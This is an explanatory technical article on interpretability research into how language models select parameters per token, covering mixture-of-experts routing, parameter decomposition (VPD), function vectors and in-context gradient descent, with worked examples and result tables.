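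Even at 74% sparsity, the largest Gemma model uses roughly 345,000 of its 1.3 million feed-forward neurons on each token, far too many to study one by one. A sparsity figure doesn't show whether different tokens use different neurons. A model that used the same quarter of its neurons for every token could have the same sparsity as one that used a different quarter for each topic.

### Experts chosen token by token

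A mixture-of-experts model has this kind of selection built in. Many of its layers contain a set of smaller feed-forward networks, the experts, in place of a single large one. A small matrix called the router gives each expert a score for the current token. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_e\,E_e(x),$$

where $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $p_e$ is a weight calculated from its score. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer uses two. A softmax over the two highest scores gives the first expert a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27, and the other two don't run. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of its 128 experts per token in each layer, and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters in a forward pass. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes the reverse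 arrangement, in which each expert selects tokens.

Experts are therefore input-dependent by design, but researchers disagree about what each expert specialises in. Jiang and colleagues compared routing across the labelled sources of a large text collection, such as ArXiv, GitHub and PubMed. They found little systematic difference and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated the test on a newer model. Some experts strongly preferred one source, but the pattern across whole layers was consistent with experts that each cover a collection of small, unrelated domains. The sources are only a rough guide to topic, so the test could miss an expert whose topic spans several of them.

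Other experts may specialise in operations. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that experts in the late layers of OLMoE-1B-7B mostly perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. An expert like this consistently makes the same few tokens more likely, but it can receive tokens from any subject, so researchers who look only at routing would miss its specialisation.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results by looking at the neurons inside the experts. They score neuron $i$ in expert $e$ by the size of its contribution over all the tokens $t$ in a sample of text:

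$$I_i^e = \Big(\sum_t \big[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\,\lVert w_i^e\rVert.$$

Here $p^e(t)$ is the weight from the router, $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $\lVert w_i^e\rVert$ is the length of the vector it adds to the output. The researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer of six models on samples of chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random sets of the same size would share about 6%.

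These figures are shares of each set, so they look higher than the Jaccard indices that Han and colleagues reported for their 46 tasks. The overlap between domains corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 8–13%. The high overlap within a domain depends on using the same format. When the format changed from free text to multiple choice within the same subject, overlap averaged only 35% across several cutoffs. Some neurons that seem to specialise in a subject may therefore specialise in a format.

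Most experts contain important neurons for several domains, but in unequal numbers. For a typical domain, between 13% and 23% of the experts, depending on the model, held 66–83% of the neurons that were important for that domain alone. The router also used these experts 4 to 26 percentage points more on text from that domain. Part of this link arises because the score for a neuron's importance includes the router's weights. The link weakened but did not disappear when Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often the model used each expert. So topic affects routing, even though a single expert rarely corresponds to a single topic.

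### Splitting the weights into pieces

The architecture fixes the boundaries of neurons and experts in advance. Parameter decomposition tries to learn better boundaries from the trained weights. It aims to write the weights as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which are needed on any token to give nearly the same output. This is possible only if many weights have little effect on the output at any given time. For example, a weight matrix may read along a direction in which the current activation is zero, or feed a neuron that stays off.

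There are many ways to split a matrix into a sum. A matrix that passes on two numbers unchanged can be split like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

or like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

If every token's activation is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the top split needs only one piece per token, while the bottom split needs both because it produces (1, 0) by adding (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). If the activations were (1, 1) and (1, −1), the bottom split would need only one piece per token and the top split would need both. The right pieces therefore depend on the data as well as the weights.

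In 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which split a network's parameters into pieces, each as large as the whole network. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered most, then ran the network again with only the top few. Training adjusted the pieces until this second run gave the original output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey describe the method's main weaknesses in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). A thousand pieces take as much memory as a thousand copies of the network. Researchers have to guess in advance how many pieces an input needs, and the method recovers the known answer in toy models only for a narrow range of settings. Its gradient estimates can also be inaccurate, as they can in attribution patching.

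Their stochastic method splits each weight matrix separately, into "subcomponents" of rank one:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming activation with $V_c$ and adds that multiple of $U_c$ to the output, so a dot product of 3 adds $3U_c$. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 entries, a subcomponent is described by 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. The method can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate computations that are in superposition.

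The stochastic method also replaces gradient estimates of importance with a more direct test. Each subcomponent has a causal importance between 0 and 1 on each input. An importance of 0 means that removing any amount of the subcomponent leaves the output unchanged, and 1 means that the model needs all of it. Small neural networks learn to predict these values. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its predicted importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.2 might keep 30% or 90% of its strength, but never less than 20%. If the output changes too much, training raises the predicted importance or adjusts the subcomponents.

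*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tested its method only on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the method to transformers by letting a subcomponent's importance depend on other tokens. Christensen and Smith trained a two-layer attention-only model on a task it could solve only by forming an induction head. The decomposition found one subcomponent in each query and key matrix, and these were important almost entirely at the positions predicted by the standard account of induction heads. The second layer's value matrix needed 11 subcomponents, probably because it has to identify one token out of 128.

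Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing certain directions in the first feed-forward layer made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport in one sentence and had little effect on the other. With so little data, the decomposition can repurpose most of the model's weights for computations that the original never performed. They added loss terms to discourage this, but two sentences can't show how the method would work on ordinary text.

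### The five terms of the loss

In April 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues applied a new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a complete small language model. It trains the subcomponents and a transformer that predicts their importance by minimising

$$L = \beta_1 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 L_{\Delta},$$

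where the coefficients $\beta$ determine how much each term counts.

The first two terms measure how far the model's output moves from the original when training partly or wholly removes subcomponents. Both use the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For the stochastic term, training removes random amounts, as before. For the adversarial term, it removes the most damaging amounts it can find within the limits set by the predicted importances.

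The search matters because some parts cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they seem unnecessary, but removing only one changes the logit by 5. VPD therefore counts both as important. Without this stricter requirement, a decomposition could have a separate piece for every text in the training data and use only that piece on that text. It would reproduce every output, but its pieces would have nothing to do with how the original model works. Switching on some of the other pieces would reveal this, because they would interfere with the right one.

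The third term penalises every use of a subcomponent:

$$L_{\text{importance}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_c g_{t,c}^{\,p},$$

where $g_{t,c}$ is the importance of subcomponent $c$ at token position $t$, $N$ is the number of positions, and $p$ is a positive constant. Otherwise the method could give everything an importance of 1 and reproduce the original perfectly.

The fourth term adds a further penalty for subcomponents that the model needs often:

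$$L_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_c g_{t,c}^{\,p}\,\log_2\Big(1+\sum_{t'} g_{t',c}^{\,p}\Big).$$

Suppose one subcomponent does eight unrelated jobs and has an importance of 1 at eight positions. Replacing it with eight subcomponents, each needed at one position, leaves the third term unchanged but reduces the fourth term, before dividing by $N$, from $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ to $8\log_2 2 = 8$. Minimizing the fourth term therefore favors separating circuits that share neurons, as in the 64-circuit construction.

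The fifth term penalises the squared entries of the remainder $\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$, the part of each matrix that the subcomponents fail to capture. The method also gives the remainder an importance of zero, so removing it should not change the output.

### A test on a four-layer model

The test model has four layers and 67 million parameters and was trained on a large collection of English text and code. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, but not its embedding and unembedding matrices, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these were ever more than negligibly important, and the model used an average of 205 of those 9,972 (2.1%) at each token position.

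| Layer | Subcomponents in use anywhere | Used per token position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

This comes to between eight and nine subcomponents per matrix, although the full matrices can have a rank of up to 768. The 2.1% figure is not directly comparable with the 26% of neurons that the largest Gemma model needs, because the two studies use different units and accept different amounts of error.

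The number of useful subcomponents doesn't seem to depend on how many the researchers allowed. When they increased the total from half to four times the original number, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, using a slightly different counting method. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available, which is one sign of feature splitting.

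A subcomponent can respond strongly to a token without affecting the output. For example, one subcomponent in a query matrix responds to most uses of verbs like "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only after words like "it" or "there", as in "there is". This is because it can affect attention only if a matching key appears earlier. Counting active subcomponents would therefore overstate how much of the model matters for a token.

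### Attention spread over several heads

Each layer of the test model has six attention heads. Circuit studies usually treat a head as one part, but VPD splits the matrices of a whole attention layer at once, so a subcomponent can extend across several heads. In the query and key matrices of layer 1, every subcomponent extended across more than one head. This alone is weak evidence that the heads work together, since a subcomponent's weights in a head might have no effect on that head's output.

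Attention to the previous token gives better evidence. One head in layer 1 would ordinarily be called the previous-token head, but several others also attend to recent tokens. In several heads, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important at more than 96% of positions, interact most strongly over short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

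The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to syntactic boundaries further back in the text, at distances that vary by head. One subcomponent is therefore used for two kinds of attention, each spread over several heads, so neither a head nor a subcomponent corresponds neatly to one kind.

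VPD can also count a subcomponent as important on almost every token. The query subcomponent is an example, so it is closer to a general-purpose component than to one the model uses only for particular inputs. Other subcomponents are much more selective, such as the key subcomponent for boundaries, which is important on 16% of tokens.

### How the model predicts "her"

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues optimised the importances again to keep only the subcomponents needed to predict this word. They used both random and adversarial removal, and 150 subcomponents remained.

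The researchers describe two main routes through these subcomponents:

1. At "princess", subcomponents in the first feed-forward layer respond to the word and pass on information associated with women. An attention value subcomponent in the last layer picks this up, and an output subcomponent writes it at "lost", where it raises the probability of "her". The attention follows the general pattern of looking at the previous token.
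2. At "lost", subcomponents in the third feed-forward layer respond to the verb and make pronouns more likely.

Removing the output subcomponent on the first route changes the model's top prediction to "his", so the route affects which pronoun the model predicts. But one of the subcomponents at "princess" also responds in unrelated contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones, so even after the frequency penalty, subcomponents do not always have a single function.

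When the researchers repeated the optimisation without random or adversarial removal, only six subcomponents remained, all on these two routes. They gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model, and they also produced "her" after "The lady lost". But when the researchers restored other subcomponents by adversarially chosen amounts, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the word, but they are not a complete explanation because they include none of the subcomponents that suppress competing predictions.

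The larger set kept a probability of 0.443 under the same kind of test, so it is far more robust, though still incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same problem as the set of six, because researchers usually remove everything outside a circuit at once. I think the set of six shows what can produce the answer, while the larger set is harder to read but better describes what the model does.

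For "The prince lost his crown", the larger set had 160 subcomponents, and 95 of the 150 from the first prompt reappeared at the same positions. The route through "princess" was missing. When the researchers ran the princess prompt using only the six subcomponents in the smaller set for the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to a male pronoun unless something in the prompt indicates otherwise.

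### How much the subcomponents recover

The figure of 205 subcomponents per position means little unless the model still works without the others, so Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much removing them increased prediction error. They also found the point in the model's original training when it had the same error, and reported how far through training this was as the share of pretraining compute recovered. They left out the remainder $\Delta$ in these tests.

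| What the model keeps | Prediction error | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents after random partial removal | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The fourth row corresponds to the 205 subcomponents. With only these, the model predicts about as well as it did after 12% of its training. The 0.23 increase in error means that the original model gives the correct next token about 26% more probability on a typical position. Error falls more slowly as training goes on, so a small increase in error can correspond to a large share of the training compute. But the claim that the model uses 2.1% of its subcomponents holds only if this increase in error is acceptable.

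Adversarial removal does much more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. The search can weaken a subcomponent only as far as its predicted importance allows, so parts that the method labels unimportant can have a large effect when certain combinations of them are weakened together.

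Perfect robustness may not be the right standard, because if circuits share neurons, a determined search can combine many small amounts of interference that would almost never coincide by chance. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the removals researchers are likely to perform, but they think much better results are possible. They don't yet know how much robustness would let explanations of single prompts add up to an explanation of the model.

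It is also unclear how well the method will scale, since a model with 67 million parameters is tiny compared with a production model. In the main comparison, VPD reproduced the model more accurately than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but it had no clear lead when the researchers trained and tested the methods on matching objectives.

### What a method that assumes modularity can show

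Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. Their loss then rewards decompositions that use few subcomponents at a time, so the sparsely used pieces VPD finds are not, by themselves, evidence that the model is modular.

If every token needed most of the weights, a sparse set of subcomponents would have reproduced the model very badly. The partial recovery in the table is therefore evidence that much of the computation can be described with few subcomponents at a time, although the missing part might be less modular. Even though no loss term rewards interpretability, the subcomponents did about as well as transcoder features on one test of it, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. In that test, a language model had to pick out an unrelated text mixed in with texts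 on which a subcomponent was important.

This is fairly good evidence for input-dependent components, but weaker evidence for modules, which should also do one job and affect little else when changed. The researchers took a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its output direction by hand to favour the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

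The edit worked, but it had side effects on other text. Ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, while fine-tuning with only ten examples did worse than the edit on text in general. Emoticons were a favourable case, which the researchers picked because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents for them alone. Pronouns would be a harder test because their subcomponents are also involved in other tasks.

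## Does the prompt build temporary machinery inside the model?

Neurons, experts and learned subcomponents are all in the weights before the model reads a prompt, even if the model uses only a few of them on each token. But each attention head also computes new keys and values from the tokens in the prompt, and these then determine how the head transforms later tokens. In a simplified form of attention, the keys and values combine into an ordinary weight matrix.

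### A matrix made from the prompt

Linear attention leaves out the softmax. The head multiplies each value $v_i$ by the dot product of its key $k_i$ and the current query $q$, then adds the results:

$$y = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q = Mq.$$

Each token contributes one rank-one matrix, which reads along the token's key and writes along its value. Suppose the prompt has two tokens, with $k_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_1 = (3, 1)$, $k_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_2 = (0, 2)$. Then

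$$M = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The query (1, 0) returns (3, 1), the first token's value, and the query (0, 1) returns (0, 2), the second token's value. The query (0.5, 0.5) returns the average of the two values, (1.5, 1.5). Another prompt would produce a different $M$ from the same trained weights, and $M$ disappears when the software drops the context.

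*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this is mathematically the same as a design from the early 1990s, in which a "slow" network with trained weights learns to write the "fast" weights of a second network while it reads its input. The comparison also reveals a limit on what $M$ can store. If the second key were (0.6, 0.8), it would overlap with the first, and the query (1, 0) would return $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2 = (3, 2.2)$. At most $d$ keys can be mutually perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, so if a prompt produces more than $d$ keys, some of them must interfere.

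Schlag and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the model correct what it had already stored. Before writing a new value, their version looks up the value currently stored under the same key and replaces some or all of it:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top,$$

where the model chooses $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, for each token.

### What softmax changes

A standard transformer keeps the softmax, so each attention head always outputs a weighted average of the values. In the two-token example, the query (1, 0) has scores of 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the head returns (2.19, 1.27), while linear attention returns (3, 1). Doubling the query doubles the linear attention output to (6, 2). With softmax, it changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12 and the output to (2.64, 1.12), which is closer to the first value but far from double the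 previous output.

A softmax head therefore has no single matrix $M$ that works for every query. Its weights come from the exponential of $k_i^\top q$, divided by the total for all tokens. Linear attention can imitate this by replacing the exponential with a product $\phi(k_i)^\top\phi(q)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function that returns a vector. In the notation of *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026), leaving out a small constant in the denominator, the output is then

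$$o_t = \frac{S_t^\top\phi(q_t)}{z_t^\top\phi(q_t)},\qquad S_t = S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)v_t^\top,\qquad z_t = z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t).$$

A fixed-size matrix, $S_t$, and a vector for the division again summarise the prompt. But no $\phi$ with finitely many entries reproduces the exponential exactly, so a softmax head has to keep every key and value. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) contrasts memory of constant size with memory that grows with the text, and combines both in one model.

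A softmax head computes $V\,\mathrm{softmax}(K^\top q)$, where $q$ is the query, the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the values. This is a small two-layer network, and both of its weight matrices come from the prompt.

### Dynamic processing

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, extend this description to the whole transformer. They redraw its matrix operations as groups of simple networks, in which the outputs of some networks become the weights of others. Their first proposition is that the redrawn system computes the same function as the standard one. The second is a count of the "dynamic parameters" that a prompt of $n$ tokens generates:

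$$D(n) = N\big[h(d_k+d_v)+2d_{\text{model}}\big]\,n,$$

where $N$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of heads per layer, $d_k$ and $d_v$ the sizes of a key and a value, and $d_{\text{model}}$ the width of the residual stream. For GPT-3, this comes to about 4.7 million per token. A 200-token prompt generates 944 million, or 0.54% of the number of trained parameters, and a prompt that fills the 2,048-token context generates 5.5%. The two numbers would be equal at about 37,000 tokens, far beyond what GPT-3 could read.

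The arithmetic is right, but it depends on a generous definition of a parameter. The term $2d_{\text{model}}$ counts the outputs that attention and feed-forward layers add to the residual stream, on the grounds that adding a vector is a transformation and the vector is its parameter. In GPT-3, these outputs make up exactly half the total. A network without attention would also have dynamic parameters of this kind. Giunti and Garavaglia caution that the ratio doesn't measure how much the dynamic parameters affect the output.

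Giunti and Garavaglia's interpretation in *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) goes much further than the propositions. They argue that the transformer works on a new principle of inference because it adapts its knowledge to the input before applying it. They illustrate this with a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human in 72.8% of conversations when a 187-word prompt gave it a personality, and in 35.5% when it had only a 21-word instruction. They say this is not a test of their framework, and it could hardly be one, since the redrawn system is equivalent to the standard transformer and so predicts the same behaviour. They also acknowledge that networks with input-dependent weights are older than the transformer.

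A related result describes the prompt as a temporary change to the trained weights. *Learning without training* (2025) compares the vector $z$ that a feed-forward layer receives when part of the context is missing with the vector $z_C$ that it receives when the context is complete. If the layer's first matrix is $W$, the smallest change to $W$ that makes up for the missing context is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(z_C - z)\,z^\top}{z^\top z},$$

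because $(W+\Delta W)z = Wz_C$. For example, if $W$ leaves vectors unchanged, $z = (1, 0)$ and $z_C = (1, 2)$, then $\Delta W$ has a 2 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for the design used in Google's Gemma models, where two matrices and a vector have to change.

The equation holds for any two vectors, as long as $z$ isn't zero, so it would hold even if the context were random text. It therefore can't show that the model has learned anything from the prompt. The change also depends on the token the model is processing. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives every position its own rank-one change, so it's hard to say that the prompt builds one temporary network.

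### Function vectors

All of this is true of any prompt. A more specific possibility is that a prompt with worked examples, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", makes the model compute a compact representation of the task, which here is to give the opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested this as follows:

1. They ran a model on many prompts that demonstrated the same task with different words, and averaged each attention head's output at the last token.
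2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and ran the model again.
3. During this second run, they replaced one head's output with its average from the first step and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They averaged these effects over all the tasks, selected the heads with the largest effects, and added up those heads' average outputs for one task. This sum is the task's function vector.

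In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they used only ten of the 448 heads. These heads attended mostly to the answers in the examples.

To test a vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the layers. They scored the model only on words that it got right when it had ten examples, so the scores show how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. These are the averages for six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation:

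| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

On 34 other tasks, with no examples in the prompt, the vectors gave an accuracy of 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. They also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an antonym 2.4% of the time, and 52.7% of the time when the antonym vector was added.

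The vector works more like a reference to a procedure than like the procedure itself. Adding a fixed vector can't produce antonyms on its own, because if it turned "hot" into "cold", adding it again would move further away from "hot", which is the antonym of "cold". Later layers have to find the antonym, which fits the finding that function vectors had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers.

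Hendel and colleagues discovered task vectors independently in the same year. As *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains, a task vector comes straight from the residual stream, without a search for important heads. The usual recipe, described in *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), is to write each example in the form "hot → cold" and average the residual stream at the arrows in a middle layer. When Todd and colleagues tried a similar average at the last token, GPT-J's score without examples rose to only 9.5%. Selecting the heads therefore removed much material irrelevant to the task.

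More recent methods differ in how they choose the heads and what they average. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects the heads whose output on a task differs most from their average output on general text, and inserts only the difference. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a separate vector from each prompt, which makes it possible to study what each example contributes.

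### When one vector is enough

In 2026, *Steerable but Not Decodable* reported tests of function vectors on 12 tasks in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The vectors worked best on changes in word form. Accuracy was 82–98% for past tenses and 85–100% for plurals, while the researchers had predicted 35–55% and 30–50%. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer and strength for each task. The vectors worked better on tasks where the model already did well without them (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), so they seem to redirect existing abilities rather than add new ones.

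Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that a single task vector acts like one worked example made by mixing the originals together. The two-token example above shows why this could be a problem. Adding the two keys and the two values gives a single pair, with key (1, 1) and value (3, 3). The resulting matrix has a 3 in every position, so it returns the same output, (3, 3), for both original queries. A matrix made from one pair always has rank one, so a mapping that sends different inputs in several independent directions needs more than one pair. Dong and colleagues predicted that task vectors would fail on such mappings and confirmed this in practical language models.

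One vector works for country-to-capital, even though every country needs a different answer, because the model has already learned the answers and the vector only has to specify which kind of fact to retrieve. Together, the two studies suggest that one vector is enough if the mapping is already in the weights, but may not be enough if the mapping exists only in the prompt's examples.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors taken from ordinary models are often weak and mixed with information about the particular question. The paper adds a term to the training loss that makes the model separate task information from question information, so a clean task vector may partly depend on such training. Inserting a vector also cannot by itself show what the vector represents. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) notes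 that earlier experiments don't distinguish a fixed direction that represents a task from an operation that depends on the input.

### From induction heads to function vectors

The heads that produce function vectors attend to earlier answers much as induction heads do, but Todd and colleagues found that some of them don't do this on other repeated text. The training histories of the two kinds of head suggest a closer connection. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, with induction scores that rose early in training and then fell as their function-vector scores rose. They saw no head change in the opposite direction.

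Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying is a simple first solution that helps the model learn a more general one. The pattern would also fit a model that reuses whichever heads already attend to the right tokens. The advantage of function-vector heads on few-shot tasks also depends on model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, they were about as important as induction heads.

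The group may not be uniform either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides these heads into "writers" and "cancellers". *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) finds little overlap between the heads that cause a model to do a task and those that represent the task in the same way in different prompts. A head can therefore be important for a task without holding a general representation of it.

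### Heads that matter but don't transfer the computation

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested this distinction on arithmetic and similar tasks. If a head's activation carries the instruction to add, copying it into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Quirke looked for such heads in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Five families of prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and times. A sixth family of factual questions served as a control.

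The experiments asked four questions about the heads:

1. Does removing the heads damage one family of prompts more than the others? In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family, Quirke found a set of five heads that did this cleanly.
2. Can a simple classifier read the type of task from the heads' activations? It identified the family correctly 76–93% of the time.
3. If the heads are missing, does restoring their original activations on the same prompt repair the damage? For some heads, restoring the activations over the prompt repaired nearly all of it. Others mattered only while the model was producing the answer.
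4. Does moving the activations to another prompt change which computation the model performs? Quirke tested this in about eight of the 15 combinations that involve computation, and found no clean case of it.

The time problems in Qwen show why the fourth question needs careful controls. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time problems and by at most 0.486 on any other family. Restoring the leading head's activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. When Quirke copied that head's activations from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem, the log-probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as probable.

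This result alone doesn't show that the head transferred addition, because the corresponding increase was 1.338 in a control where both problems asked for the same operation. Answers of the wrong kind also became more probable. The activations evidently transferred general information about the source prompt, not the choice of operation. This is to be expected, since the head is in the first layer and can read only the tokens' embeddings.

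Moving other heads' activations to a different problem had almost no effect. Removing one head in Llama hurt performance on digit problems, and Quirke reversed all of that damage by restoring the head while the model processed the prompt. But moving the head's activations from one problem to another changed the log-probability of the first problem's answer by only 0.001.

A negative result like this could also mean that the method is too weak to detect a transfer. Quirke therefore applied a similar method to a function vector in Qwen. The vector raised success on comparison questions from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt didn't say which comparison to make. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at 0%. He also trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract, using three random starts. In one of the three, a vector could reverse the requested operation. It raised the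 rate of the other operation's answer from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control.

The method can therefore supply a missing instruction in a real model, but Quirke had no case of it overruling an explicit instruction in one. This weakens the negative result for heads, because the heads would have had to overrule an instruction. Todd and colleagues' antonym vector often overrode the word "synonym" in GPT-J, but they added the vector again at every new token, and their model, task and wording were different.

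Quirke also looked for a direction in Qwen's residual stream that would switch between plus and minus inside expressions such as $(a \pm b)\times c$. A classifier could read the operation easily, but adding the direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The true success rate could be as high as about 11%, and the intervention was very weak in one of the two directions. The study shows that a head can matter for a task, carry readable information about it and repair damage on the same prompt without holding an instruction that works in other prompts. Feed-forward layers or larger groups of heads could still carry the choice of operation.

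### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

The most ambitious account of temporary machinery is that the transformer trains a small model inside itself on the examples in the prompt. The clearest case is linear regression. The prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ generated by $y_i = w^\top x_i$ with hidden weights $w$, followed by a new input $x_q$. The transformer has to predict $w^\top x_q$.

Ordinary gradient descent would start with a guess of $w = 0$ and reduce the average squared error $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$. After one step of size $\eta$, the guess and the prediction are

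$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad w_1^\top x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q).$$

The prediction has the form of linear attention, with the inputs as keys, the answers as values and the new input as the query. Suppose the hidden weights are (2, 1) and the examples are $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with $y_1 = 2$, and $x_2 = (1, 1)$ with $y_2 = 3$. The sum of $y_i x_i$ is (5, 3), so a step of 0.8, averaged over the two examples, gives $w_1 = (2, 1.2)$. For the new input (0, 1), the head predicts 1.2, but the correct answer is 1. A second step, which a second layer could perform, moves the estimated weights to (1.92, 1.12), closer overall to the hidden weights.

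Trained networks do find this solution. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), a single layer of linear attention trained on many such problems had the same error as one step of gradient descent. The errors also matched on inputs unlike those in training, and when the trained weights were averaged with the hand-constructed ones. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains this theoretically by showing that a single layer of this kind can't do better than one gradient step.

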